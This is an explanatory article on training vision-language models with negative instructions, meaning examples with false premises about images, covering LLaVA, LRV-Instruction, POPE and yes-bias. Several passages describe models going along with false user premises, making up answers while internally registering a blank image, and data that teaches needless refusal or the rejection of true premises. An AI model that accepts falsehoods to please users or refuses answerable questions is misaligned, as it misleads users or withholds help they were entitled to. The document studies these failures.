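# Negative instructions in visual instruction tuning: training multimodal models to reject false premises about images

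## What a false premise about an image is, and how these models are taught to follow instructions

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and responds in text. It can, for instance, describe a photograph, read a chart or answer a question about a street scene. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through visual instruction tuning, which is further training on examples that each contain an image, an instruction and the desired response.

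In nearly all of these examples the instruction fits the image, but real questions sometimes do not. *The Promise of Premise* (Mahendru, Prabhu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a photograph of a dog and the question "What color is the bird?", to which a system of that time might confidently answer "red". A false premise is something a question wrongly assumes about the image, in this case that it contains a bird. A negative instruction is a training example that deliberately includes a false premise, along with a response that denies or corrects it. A positive instruction is one whose premises are all true of the image.

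### The parts of a vision-language model

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to these systems, divides them into an image encoder, a mechanism that connects vision to language, and a language model. LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built and released, is a simple case and the historical model for much that followed. Its encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI had already trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, Z. The connector is a single trainable matrix W, which gives

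H = W · Z

The vectors in H have the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model is Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA. It receives the image vectors and the question as one sequence and produces the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Other designs vary the connector. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one family that uses a small set of trained query vectors to collect information from the encoder. It also describes a few models, such as Fuyu-8B, that have no pre-trained encoder and feed in patches of raw pixels through a linear projection. The three-part plan is still in use. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder, a language model and a two-layer network between them that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one vector. In the preceding Qwen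 generation, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors enter the language model's context like any other token embedding.

The language model receives the picture and the question as neighbouring parts of one sequence, and no separate component checks the question's premises against the picture before the reply begins. The language model has to do any such checking itself, and it has to learn this in training.

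### Training on image, instruction and response

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and visual instruction tuning keeps that objective. For an answer of L tokens, x₁ to x_L, the model assigns the probability

p(answer | image, instruction) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | image, instruction, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

with the product running from i = 1 to L. Training adjusts the weights so that the probability of the given answer rises. Only the answer tokens, and the marker that ends the answer, count towards the loss. The instruction is there as context. Nothing in the formula rewards a model for detecting that an instruction is false, unless the target answer contains the correction.

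LLaVA's training had two stages. In the first, Liu and colleagues used about 595,000 pairs of images and captions and trained only W, so that the language model, which stayed fixed, could use the image vectors. In the second, they trained both W and Vicuna, with CLIP still frozen, on 158,000 examples: 58,000 from conversations about a picture, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that call for reasoning. LLaVA's behaviour as an assistant came mostly from the second stage. On a 90-question test, the fully tuned model reached 85.1% of a reference system's score, against 21.5% without instruction tuning. GPT-4 judged the test and had also written the training data, which may have inflated the tuned model's score but is very unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

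Humans wrote almost none of the text in those 158,000 examples. The team gave a text-only version of GPT-4 the captions and object positions from COCO, a large collection of annotated everyday photographs, and had it write questions and answers as if it could see the picture. For conversations, the prompt allowed only questions with definite answers. These could be about things that are clearly not in the image, so LLaVA's data included some "no" answers. In one of the prompt's sample conversations, about a photo of a lone skier, the questioner asks whether any other people are visible, and the answer is no.

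That question is still a positive instruction by the definition above, because it leaves open whether there are other people and so has no false premise to correct.

### Existence questions and presupposing questions

A photograph from *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* illustrates the distinction. In that paper, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) built LRV-Instruction, a large training set that includes negative instructions. The photograph has dense captions, which are short human-written descriptions of many regions of one image, with their positions. These describe a herd of elephants on rocks, a woman in a yellow dress, a man in an orange shirt, a group of green chairs and a group of white umbrellas. People on a deck are watching the elephants. The list has no zebra. Other captions of the same photograph call the chairs blue, so chair colour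 is a bad subject for a test. The questions about this picture below are illustrations, except where a source is named.

Suppose an image shows elephants and no zebra. "Is there a zebra?" is an existence question, and the ordinary answer "no" is correct. "What is the zebra doing?" is a presupposing question, because expected answers such as "grazing" or "standing still" imply that there is a zebra. To be accurate, a model has to reply instead that there is no zebra and that the animals are elephants. Such a reply is a premise rejection, even without the correction about the elephants.

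The grammatical form of a question is a poor guide to whether it presupposes something about an image. "Is the zebra drinking?" is a yes-or-no question, yet it presupposes a zebra, and a bare "no" would leave the user believing there is one. "How many zebras are there?" seems to presuppose zebras, but it can be answered with "zero". Mahendru and colleagues met this problem when they wrote software to extract premises from questions. They represented each premise as an object, an object with an attribute, or two objects with a relation between them. "What brand of racket is the man holding?" thus has three premises: there is a man, there is a racket, and the man is holding the racket. If any premise is false for an image, the whole question is irrelevant to that image. The team filtered out existence and counting questions because one cannot tell what they imply without knowing the answer.

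Current models handle the two kinds of question very differently. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, took 258 photographs and paired an object in each with an absent object that looks like it, such as a newspaper that is there and a magazine that is not. They put the same pairs to ten models from the Qwen, Seed, Gemma and LLaMA families, running five of the models a second time in a mode that reasons before answering. The averages over all fifteen runs were:

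| What the question was about | Correct |
|---|---|
| Whether the real object is present | 97.36% |
| Whether the absent look-alike is present | 77.78% |
| Where an ordinary absent object is | 72.76% |
| Where the absent look-alike is | 43.51% |

The second and fourth rows use the same image and the same absent object, but scores fell 34 points when the question assumed the look-alike was present instead of asking whether it was. The models often answered correctly when asked directly whether the magazine was there, so much of the failure cannot be a failure to see. The drop varied widely between models. Qwen3.5-Plus without reasoning went from 79.84% to 74.81%, while the small Gemma-3-4B went from 62.79% to 1.94%. A look-alike is also a hard negative, a false premise close to the truth, and the gap between the last two rows shows the effect of that closeness.

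False premises in questions can influence people too. In an experiment reported in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975), 150 students watched a short film shot from inside a car. A third were then asked directly about things that were not in the film, such as whether they had seen a school bus. Another third were asked questions that presupposed those things, such as whether they had seen the children getting on the school bus. The rest were asked neither kind. A week later, all the students answered the direct questions. The share of "yes" responses was 29.2% among those who had been asked the presupposing questions, 15.6% among those who had been asked the direct ones, and 8.4% among the rest. The parallel with vision-language models is limited because the students were answering from memory, and Loftus took the result to show that a question can alter the memory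 itself. A vision-language model has the image vectors in its context while it answers.

### Absent things and misdescribed things

The zebra is absent from the image, but a premise can also be false about something that is present. "Why are the umbrellas black?" misdescribes the white umbrellas, and "Why have the people on the deck turned their backs on the elephants?" gets a relation wrong, since according to the captions the people are watching the herd. Bai and colleagues sort the errors in models' own descriptions in a similar way, into wrong object categories, attributes and relations. They count actions and numbers as attributes, while other researchers list them separately.

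The two kinds of falsehood require different checks. To reject the zebra, a model has to establish that there is none anywhere in the picture. To reject the black umbrellas, it has to find the umbrellas and identify their colour correctly. It can then give a useful correction by saying that there is no zebra, or by stating the umbrellas' actual colour.

Some questions could belong to either type. "What is the woman in the red dress looking at?" could refer to a woman who is not in the elephant picture, or it could misdescribe the woman in yellow. A good reply covers both readings, for example by saying that there is a woman in a yellow dress but none in red. Mahendru and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by choosing images in which exactly one premise of the question is false. They would match "Is the big red dog old?" with a picture of a big white dog or a small red one, but never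 a small white one.

### Four situations that call for different replies

False premises are easy to confuse with other reasons a model might have for not simply answering.

| Situation | Illustration | A suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| A false premise about a valid image | "What is the zebra doing?" | There is no zebra. The animals are elephants. |
| A question the image cannot settle | "What is the woman in the yellow dress called?" | The picture does not show her name. |
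| A missing or wrong image | "How many elephants are there?", sent with a blank picture | The picture is blank. Could you send it again? |
| A harmful request | A request for help in stalking the woman | The model declines to help. |

The woman in the second row exists and presumably has a name, so there is nothing to correct, but the image lacks the evidence needed to answer. LLaVA's skier conversation includes a similar question, whether the skiing is cross-country or downhill, and the sample answer is that the photograph is not conclusive, though cross-country is more likely. Whether a question can be answered depends on the information available to the answerer. In LRV-Instruction, one of Liu and colleagues' sample questions for the elephant picture is whether the baby elephant is gray or brown. GPT-4, which was working only from the captions, wrote that it could not determine the colour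 without visual data. That was true for GPT-4, but using this answer to train a model that does have the photograph teaches it to hold back for no reason.

When an image is missing, the problem is with the input as a whole, and the question may be entirely reasonable. Answering as though the image were there is known as a mirage. Saying that the image is missing can lower a model's test score. Liu and colleagues found that text-only GPT-4 failed a substantial number of questions on a school science test because it reported that it lacked context such as images or plots.

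Harmful requests belong to a different branch of safety work, because their premises may all be true and the problem is what the user wants done. The LLaVA team handled these requests at release with two filters outside the model, one for the user's text and one for uploaded images.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "refuse", which is used in all four settings. In work on negative instructions, it means rejecting the premise. The user still gets an answer, usually a better one, because someone asking about the zebra can probably use the information that the animals are elephants.

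### Irrelevant questions before instruction tuning

Researchers in visual question answering, the task of answering questions about pictures, had studied the problem some years earlier. The systems of the time chose answers from a fixed list. Ray, Christie and colleagues (2016) observed in *Question Relevance in VQA* that these systems always gave an answer. Given a picture and the question "What is the capital of Argentina?", such a system could answer "fire hydrant". Ray and colleagues separated such questions, which need no image, from visual questions with a false premise. To collect false-premise questions, they paired images with random questions and had three workers judge whether each question applied to its image. The question did not apply in 79% of the 10,793 pairs. Their best detector averaged about 74% accuracy across the two classes, where guessing would score 50%.

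They also tested whether people wanted this. Workers compared a system that always answered with one that first ran the detectors and, if a question seemed irrelevant, replied that it did not seem meaningful for the image. The workers preferred the second system in 65.8% of cases and the first in 1.6%. More than 80% of the questions were irrelevant, so the result is weak evidence of how users would feel in ordinary use, where most questions are relevant.

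Random pairing also makes false premises easy to detect, because the question often has nothing to do with the picture. Mahendru and colleagues therefore searched for the most similar image in which a single premise is false. For a question about the colour of a fork, their method found another picture of food, with chopsticks instead of a fork. This produced 53,911 examples, each with the false premise identified. They checked a thousand by hand and found that the premise was false in 97.3%. Over nine tenths of the examples concern absent objects, and the rest concern wrong attributes. The researchers also tried relations but found it hard to get non-trivial examples, partly because two verbs seldom exclude each other the way two colours do.

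Both teams treated the problem as classification, using a detector to decide whether a question is relevant. As a next step, Ray and colleagues suggested that a system shown a picture of a cat and asked what the woman is wearing should reply "There is no woman." A model that writes free text can produce that sentence without a separate detector, and visual instruction tuning can teach it to do so directly by including the question in the training data with that sentence as the target response.

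## Why training on positive examples alone leaves a model accepting false premises

In May 2023, Li, Du and colleagues published the first systematic measurements of how instruction-tuned vision-language models handle questions about absent objects. Their paper, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a test made up of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" For each of 500 COCO photographs, they asked about three objects that were in the picture and three that were not, so "yes" was the right answer half the time.

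They chose the absent objects in three ways. In the random setting, they picked objects at random from those missing from the picture. In the popular setting, they picked the missing objects that appear most often in the whole collection. In the adversarial setting, they picked the missing objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture, such as a keyboard when the picture shows a laptop and a mouse. The table gives the share of "yes" answers in each setting.

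| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial | Accuracy in the adversarial setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 99.97% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 50.00% |
| LLaVA | 95.37% | 97.37% | 99.10% | 50.77% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 96.23% | 98.63% | 98.67% | 50.67% |
| InstructBLIP | 55.20% | 62.57% | 68.97% | 74.37% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.83% | 64.10% | 66.67% | 66.60% |

Three of the five models answered "yes" to almost everything. This tendency to affirm whatever a question suggests is yes-bias.

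A program that always prints "yes" shows how little such scores mean. On 1,500 questions about present objects and 1,500 about absent ones, it gets the first half right and the second half wrong, for an accuracy of 0.50. Its precision (the share of its "yes" answers that are right) is also 0.50, and its recall (the share of present objects it affirms) is 1. The F1 score, which combines the two, is

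F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 1 / (0.50 + 1) ≈ 0.67

Liu and colleagues, who built LRV-Instruction, reported an accuracy of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.66 for LLaVA-13B in all three settings. Li and colleagues' own figures for LLaVA are slightly higher, with accuracies from 0.51 to 0.54. A coin toss would get an F1 of 0.50, so a model can score above chance on this measure just by agreeing.

Liu and colleagues attribute the bias to training data. They compared the instruction sets behind these five models and found no hard negative instructions in any of them. That is consistent with LLaVA's bias, but InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 also lacked such examples and answered "yes" much closer to half the time. A lack of negative instructions therefore does not by itself determine how a model answers existence questions. InstructBLIP was trained on a wide range of public question-answering datasets, which may have helped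 it on these questions. It did much worse when an instruction assumed something false. On LRV-Instruction's test items that gave real objects the wrong attributes, GPT-4 gave InstructBLIP's replies an average accuracy grade of 2.18 out of 10.

### What the training loss leaves open

With θ for the model's weights, and vₙ, qₙ and aₙ for the image, question and target answer of the nth of N training examples, the loss that visual instruction tuning minimises is

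L(θ) = −(1/N) Σₙ log p_θ(aₙ | qₙ, vₙ)

The training loss is a sum with one term for each training example, so it doesn't measure how a model responds to pairings of image and question that never occur in training. Two models could give identical answers to every training question but differ when shown a photograph of an elephant and asked "What is the zebra doing?" One replies that there is no zebra, and the other that the zebra is grazing. If no training example pairs an image with a false-premise question, both models have the same loss, so the loss does not favor the first.

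When asked what a zebra is doing in an image that has no zebra, the model must still produce an answer, which depends on how it generalises from the questions it was trained on. In positive examples, a question about what an animal is doing always comes with an answer that describes the animal doing it. A model can learn from the wording alone that the reply to "What is the zebra doing?" should open with "The zebra is". Because each token depends on the earlier ones, that opening makes a correction unlikely.

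Pre-training on ordinary text, which contains plenty of corrections, may counteract this tendency, so some models tuned only on positive examples may still reject some false premises. But the argument implies that nothing in the tuning protects that ability. When Liu and colleagues tuned a model on positive instructions alone, it classified fewer than one in ten negative instructions correctly.

### How much a model loses by ignoring the image

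Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) state part of this argument mathematically in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They studied mirages using blank and wrong images. Their first proposition compares the best possible model with the best model that does not use the image.

Let V be the image, Q the question and A the answer. The entropy H(A | Q, V) is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains once both question and image are known, and H(A | Q) is the uncertainty that remains when only the question is known. Suppose the true distribution of answers in some situation is p and a model predicts r. Its expected loss is then

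H(p) + KL(p ‖ r)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the best a model can do is to predict the true distribution. A model that uses the image can bring its loss down to H(A | Q, V). A model that ignores the image can only match the distribution of answers to each question, which brings its loss down to H(A | Q). The gap between them is

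H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known.

A small example shows how it varies. Suppose that 95% of the training answers to "What colour is the banana?" are "yellow" and 5% are "green", and that the picture always settles the matter. The uncertainty without the picture is

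−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

and with the picture it is zero. Ignoring the image therefore costs 0.29 bits per question. If the umbrellas in the same data come equally often in four colours, ignoring the image costs log₂ 4 = 2 bits on each question about an umbrella. A dataset made up mostly of banana questions puts little pressure on a model to look.

The same calculation applies to one part of the answer, whether it accepts or rejects the question's premise. In positive-only data every answer accepts the premise, so there is no uncertainty about this choice and the image adds 0 bits. The image adds 0.47 bits if a tenth of the questions have false premises and 1 bit if half do, provided the wording does not give them away. Training only on positive examples may thus push a model to look at the umbrellas' colour but not to check whether there are any umbrellas. This argument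 uses the formula from Ahmed and colleagues but goes beyond what they proved.

The overall gap between a model's performance with and without the image depends heavily on the questions. Ahmed and colleagues put questions from ten domains to five commercial and open models with the image removed, and at least one of the five was right on 46% of them. Much of that was luck, because many of the questions were multiple-choice or yes-or-no. On the open-ended questions the figure was 17.5%. Having the image raised accuracy by anywhere from 1 percentage point on a set of expert medical questions to 77 on scanned documents. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, with six open-weight models and 540 images from public benchmarks. On the benchmarks' original questions, the models scored 40% to 69% with the image and 5% to 9% without it. So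 for many ordinary questions the image helps a great deal, and a model that ignored it would be penalized in training. But as long as all the examples are positive, checking the premise against the image contributes nothing to the gap, so training does not push the model to do it.

The proposition also concerns only the best attainable loss. Ahmed and colleagues note that it shows the loss cannot rule out a model that ignores the image, but not that training will produce one. They suspect that training tends toward such a model because the language model starts out heavily pre-trained. It can already predict much of the answer from the question, which leaves only a weak signal for improving the visual part of the model.

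### Filling in the likely image

The second proposition is about what a model does with input that training never covered. The loss contains no term for a blank image (written ∅) or for an image that the question is not about, so it does not determine the answer there. Ahmed and colleagues then suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually go with such a question:

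p_θ(a | q, ∅) = ∫ p_θ(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv ≈ p_θ(a | q, v*)

Here p̂(v | q) is how likely each image v is given the question q, according to the training data, and v* is the most likely image. When someone sends a blank picture and asks what the zebra is doing, the model answers roughly as it would for a typical picture of a zebra. People tend to photograph and ask about noteworthy things, so the filled-in image leans towards the noteworthy. Ahmed and colleagues use this to explain why invented readings of medical scans lean towards alarming findings.

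The first half of the proposition follows from the definition of the loss. The averaging is an assumption about how networks generalise, and the formula holds only if that assumption is correct. The assumption is at least consistent with one of the paper's experiments, in which fine-tuning on valid examples alone raised a model's rate of mirages from 0.447 to 0.964.

Both the proof and that experiment deal with blank and wrong images, so extending them to false questions about a valid image is an inference. A question about a zebra paired with a photograph of elephants is just as absent from positive-only data as one paired with a blank picture, so the loss constrains the model's answer equally little in both cases. The averaging is less certain to carry over, because a blank picture contains nothing that contradicts an imagined zebra, whereas the elephant photograph gives the model evidence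 of something else. The model would have to add a zebra to a scene it can otherwise describe correctly.

*Describe, Don't Ask* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in a different kind of training, where a model learns to pick out small details in a full image from a copy of itself that sees an enlarged crop. Earlier versions of this training used about 6,000 questions about particular image regions, written by a much larger model. Every question assumed that its target was present, and the paper observes that this left the trained models prone to giving a definite answer when the target was absent. Shen and colleagues replaced the questions with general requests to describe a region's parts, colours, counts or text, without naming any object. The Qwen3.5 models trained this way were less easily misled by questions about absent objects. The evidence for this is a set of individual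 cases, not a measured rate, but it suggests that the problem is not limited to 2023 models or to training on fixed target answers.

### Other explanations and what they predict

Positive-only data is one explanation among several, and they predict different patterns of error.

| Explanation | Where a model should go wrong |
|---|---|
| Positive-only training | On false premises of every kind, including obvious ones |
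| Weak vision | On small, unclear or look-alike things, even when the question is neutral |
| Language priors and co-occurrence | On things that are common or typical of the scene |
| Errors in long synthetic captions | In its own descriptions as well as in its answers |
| Learned compliance | More or less often depending on the wording, with the image unchanged |

Weak vision causes some failures. Bai and colleagues point out that even the best image encoders lose information, which the language model then cannot use. In tests by Wang and colleagues, models made more mistakes about look-alikes even when the question only asked whether the object was there.

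The evidence for priors and co-occurrence is also good. When Li and colleagues had four models describe COCO images, between 42% and 55% of the objects they invented came from the ten most common of COCO's 80 categories. In pictures with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with one. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a model shown a kitchen with a refrigerator is likely to affirm that there is a microwave. Some newer tests exploit this by deleting an object from a photograph and leaving its surroundings in place. According to *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026), questions about the deleted object are harder because the surroundings still make it plausible.

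Priors explain which falsehoods a model is most likely to accept, but they cannot be the main reason for LLaVA's results on POPE. In the random setting, the absent objects had no special connection with the scene, and LLaVA still answered "yes" for 91% of them.

The caption explanation attributes the problem to the training data. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's target answers without seeing the pictures, so some of them may describe things that are not there. Li and colleagues found an invented object in 32.7% of LLaVA's short captions, compared with 3.7% of InstructBLIP's. InstructBLIP's training texts were shorter and came mostly from existing datasets. LLaVA's captions were also more than seven times as long, which gave it more opportunities for error. The gap was smaller as a share of all objects mentioned, where 10.5% of LLaVA's were invented, compared with 2.6% of InstructBLIP's. Researchers disagree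 about the role of detail. Bai and colleagues cite one group that blames training captions for leaving out positions, attributes and minor objects, and another that blames them for including more than a model can make out. Either way, this explanation mainly addresses what models invent unprompted, and is less useful for explaining why a model accepts an object that the user has mentioned.

Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which researchers call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect is about 10%, and mentions reluctance to contradict the presumed authority behind a questionnaire as one possible cause. A model has no such social motive, but training may still have rewarded agreeable answers. One sign of this is that wording matters even when the picture stays the same. Ahmed and colleagues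 found that an instruction to answer directly raised one model's mirage rate from 0.447 to 0.899.

A model's tendency to agree with the user is hard to separate from the effects of positive-only training, because a model could learn to agree from thousands of examples in which the user is always right. It could also learn this from training on human preferences, since people may favour answers that agree with them.

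*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) attributes yes-bias to an uneven distribution of attention inside the trained network, and observes that earlier papers had only tentatively proposed unbalanced training data as a cause. The two explanations are compatible, since unbalanced data could cause the uneven attention. The criticism is still fair, because the evidence doesn't show how much of the failure in any given model comes from positive-only training. The loss argument shows only that such training permits the failure, and the results of tuning on different data suggest that it contributes.

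### Cannot see it, or sees it but goes along

One way to tell whether a model had the relevant information when it gave a false answer is to ask about the same absent object twice, once directly and once in a question that presupposes it. Wang and colleagues found a 34-point drop between the two. This suggests that models often go along with a falsehood they can detect, though part of the drop may come from the grading, which counts a bare "yes" or "no" as wrong when a question presupposes the object.

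POPE's results contain similar evidence. The published percentages imply that LLaVA answered "no" to only 139 of the 3,000 questions in the random setting, and that 136 of those answers were right. If it had been blind to the objects, about half of them would have been wrong. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate a model's ability to distinguish two cases from its leaning towards one answer. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies it to a task in which models judge whether two photographs show the same animal. Let h be the share of "yes" answers when "yes" is right and f the share when it is wrong, and let z convert a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

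d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

A d′ of 0 means a model cannot tell present objects from absent ones, and a negative c means it is biased towards answering "yes". In the random setting, LLaVA's d′ is about 1.5 and its c is about −2.1. An unbiased model with the same d′ would be right about 77% of the time, but LLaVA was right 54% of the time. In the adversarial setting, its d′ falls below 1, so it was also worse there at telling present objects from absent ones. These estimates are rough because LLaVA rarely denied that a present object was there, but they suggest that much of its failure came from its bias towards "yes".

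Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, looked for the same distinction inside the models. They put 1,000 questions to each of nine open-weight models, first with the right image and then with a black one. They tested whether the black image made statements such as "The image is completely black" more probable, how far it shifted the model's probabilities for its next words, and whether the model answered anyway.

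In 5.6% of the 9,000 cases, the black image barely registered. In another 18.6%, it registered but had little effect on the answer. In 28.1%, it registered and changed the probabilities, but the model still made up an answer. In the remaining 47.8%, the model declined to answer or said the picture was blank. The boundary between the second and third groups depends on a threshold, and other reasonable settings put the third group between 14.7% and 35.8%.

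Hong and Quan also trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal states whether the image was black, and it reached at least 99% accuracy for every model. The information was therefore present, but the model may not have used it to choose its answer. Larger models did not do better than smaller ones of the same generation. The share of made-up answers of the third kind rose from 25.5% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to 40.1% in the 72-billion one. The later Qwen3-VL models responded to a black image with a refusal in 93% to 98% of cases. Hong and Quan attribute the change to newer post-training, which would mean that training can correct this behaviour.

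A black picture is much easier to notice than a missing zebra, and Hong and Quan's tests involved no pressure from a user, so their percentages are weak evidence about false premises in ordinary photographs. The problem persists in such photographs, where *Grounding the Ungroundable* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes the recognition of absent objects as still fragile in the strongest published systems that answer a question and mark the evidence in the image. The paper's own system has a second, smaller model check the premise without seeing the first model's answer. On a benchmark where 27% of the questions ask about something absent, it scored 54.65 against 45.53 for the best earlier system, and most of the gain came from those questions. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the separate check.

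Whether a model can detect a falsehood affects what negative instructions can teach it. If its visual features show that an image contains no zebra, training on answers that say so can teach it to reply accordingly. If those features do not distinguish a magazine from a newspaper, the same training rewards it for rejecting the magazine on other grounds, such as the wording of the question, and it may then reject questions whose premises are true.

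## Writing negative instructions: LRV-Instruction step by step

LRV-Instruction established negative instructions as a training method, and its published prompts show almost every step of how to create such data. *Aligning Large Multi-Modal Model with Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) described the first of two versions of the set, with 120,000 instructions, of which 35,000 were negative. By May 2024, when Liu and colleagues presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR, the set had grown to 400,000 instructions and included three kinds of false premise instead of two.

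### From captions to instructions

Most of the method uses Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with dense captions. A typical image has 21 captioned regions, and the elephant picture has about twice as many. As with LLaVA, a version of GPT-4 that could not see images wrote the training text. It received the captions as a list, with the position and size of the box around each region. One line, for the bucket in the elephant picture, gives the caption "an orange bucket on the ground", a top-left corner at (91, 341), a width of 38 and a height of 36.

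Such lists often describe the same thing several times. The elephant picture has one caption for a woman in a long dress and another for a woman in a yellow dress, and GPT-4 could easily take them for two women. The team therefore told GPT-4 in the prompt that boxes that overlap heavily may refer to the same object.

For positive instructions, the team picked ten tasks at random for each image from a list of 16, which included captioning, multiple-choice questions, reading text and spotting anomalies. They then told GPT-4 to write 20 instructions with answers of fewer than 30 words, because long answers in earlier synthetic data often included details that were not in the picture. Some positive instructions have "no" as their answer, such as a question about whether the picture implies that the people are afraid of the elephants.

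For negative instructions, GPT-4 received the same kind of list but had to write six "misleading instructions" about things that are not in the image, mixing questions with statements and commands. It also had to explain why each was misleading. With a second prompt, it wrote six about "existing objects but wrong attributes". Each explanation became the target answer for its instruction, so each request produced six complete training examples.

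The paper prints GPT-4's full output for a photograph of a surfer. GPT-4 wrote instructions about things absent from the photograph, including a red bird on the surfboard, a green umbrella on the beach, a shark, a cluster of palm trees, a sunset and a second surfer. Most of these could easily appear in a surfing picture, which makes them hard negatives, although the prompt never asked for plausible ones. Several of the instructions also presuppose that the missing thing is there, such as one that asks the model to identify the interaction between the surfer and the shark.

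### Three kinds of false premise

Liu and colleagues call the three kinds nonexistent object manipulation, existent object manipulation and knowledge manipulation. The first two illustrative examples below use the elephant picture, and the third uses a news photograph captioned "President Nixon greets the Apollo 11 astronauts aboard the USS Hornet, July 1969".

| Kind | Negative instruction | Target answer |
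|---|---|---|
| Absent object | Describe the crocodile lying beside the baby elephant. | There is no crocodile in the picture. The baby elephant is behind an adult elephant. |
| Wrong attribute | What might someone keep in the purple bucket on the ground? | The bucket is orange, not purple. |
| Altered knowledge | Does the photograph show President Johnson greeting the Apollo 8 astronauts? | No. President Nixon greets the Apollo 11 astronauts aboard the USS Hornet, July 1969. |

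The category names are slightly narrower than their contents. The prompt for absent objects also covered activities, attributes and interactions that are not in the image, so a wrong attribute could appear in either category.

To produce the altered-knowledge examples, GPT-4 changed names, events, dates or other key facts in a caption and then turned the result into a yes-or-no question. The target answer is "No" followed by the original caption. In the paper's example, a chart shows COVID-19 cases in Japan from April to October 2020, and the question is whether it shows influenza cases in France from March to October 2020. The changed details in these examples include countries, years, people and words such as "increase" and "decrease".

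"Did the image show influenza cases in France?" is a neutral question, like "Is there a zebra?", and a plain "no" answers it correctly. It has no false premise under the definition used for the other two kinds. It may still teach a model to compare a question's details with the image. The model can check the chart by reading its title and axes, but to check the Nixon photograph it has to recognise the people or the occasion. If it can't, training on the target answer rewards guessing.

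### What the filters removed and what they left in

The team filtered the output lightly, removing multiple-choice questions that came without choices and answers longer than 30 words. Ten expert annotators then checked 500 randomly chosen examples against the images. They found 91% of the instructions appropriate for the image and 85% of the answers acceptable, with a margin of error of about three percentage points on the second figure. If the 85% rate holds for all 400,000 instructions, around 60,000 target answers are faulty.

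Training on random mistakes makes a model less confident, but the correct answer stays the most probable one because 85% of the targets are still correct. Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse because the model can learn the pattern.

The method has at least one built-in pattern. GPT-4 knew only what the captions mentioned, so it treated anything they left out as absent. Its explanation for the palm trees is that the boxes contain "no mention of any palm trees". People who caption regions tend to skip small or dull things, so some of these "absent" objects are probably in the picture. Suppose the data contain 30 instructions that rightly treat a visible wristwatch as present and 10 that wrongly treat one as absent, and nothing else tells the two groups apart. The loss is then lowest when the model denies a visible wristwatch with probability

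10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25

That would be training in false rejection.

Two of the six negative instructions in the surfer sample have another fault. Their explanations show that the captions do not support the premise, but not that it is false. One wrong-attribute instruction calls the sky a morning sky, and GPT-4 explains that a light blue sky "does not necessarily mean it's morning". Another says the surfer is performing a complex trick, and the explanation is that raising his arms for balance does not imply one. Six instructions are far too few to estimate a rate, but both examples train a model to contradict a user who may be right.

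The captions are uneven too. One caption for the surfer photo says that the man is standing on the board, and another says that he is falling off it. One names the photographer, and one says that a magazine will soon publish the photo, which nobody could tell from looking at it.

The wording of the negatives is a subtler problem. Five of the six wrong-attribute instructions for the surfer contain a phrase such as "isn't he?", "isn't that" or "don't you think?". None of the 40 positive instructions that the paper prints for two other photographs has one. If this is typical, a model could learn to reject any instruction containing a phrase that seeks agreement, without looking at the picture. In terms of the mutual information from the previous section, the image would add close to 0 bits because the wording would already reveal whether the premise is true.

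Some replies from a tuned model suggest that it picked up on wording. When told that a hot air balloon could be spotted above the trees, the model called the statement false and pointed to "the misleading phrase 'can be spotted'". Its other replies often refer to what the image "mentions", which makes sense for GPT-4, which had a list of captions, but not for a model with a photograph.

### GAVIE, the grading scheme

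The answers to negative instructions are free text, so the team could not simply check them against an answer key. They devised GAVIE (GPT4-Assisted Visual Instruction Evaluation), in which GPT-4 grades the replies of several models. GPT-4 receives the image's captions and bounding boxes, the instruction and the replies. It gives each reply two scores from 0 to 10, one for accuracy (how well the reply matches the image content) and one for relevancy (how directly it follows the instruction). For altered-knowledge questions, it compares the reply with a reference answer.

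One example concerns a tray of takeaway food and the instruction not to overlook the red wine glass beside the white container. There is no wine glass in the captions. GPT-4 scored three of the replies as follows:

| Reply | Relevancy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Says the instruction is misleading because the image has no red wine glass | 10 | 10 |
| Says it can see the wine glass | 6 | 1 |
| Describes the meal without mentioning the glass | 2 | 8 |

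A reply can thus score 8 for accuracy without rejecting the premise, leaving the user to believe that the wine glass is there. Accuracy and relevancy scores have to be read together, and even then they do not show what share of false premises a model rejected.

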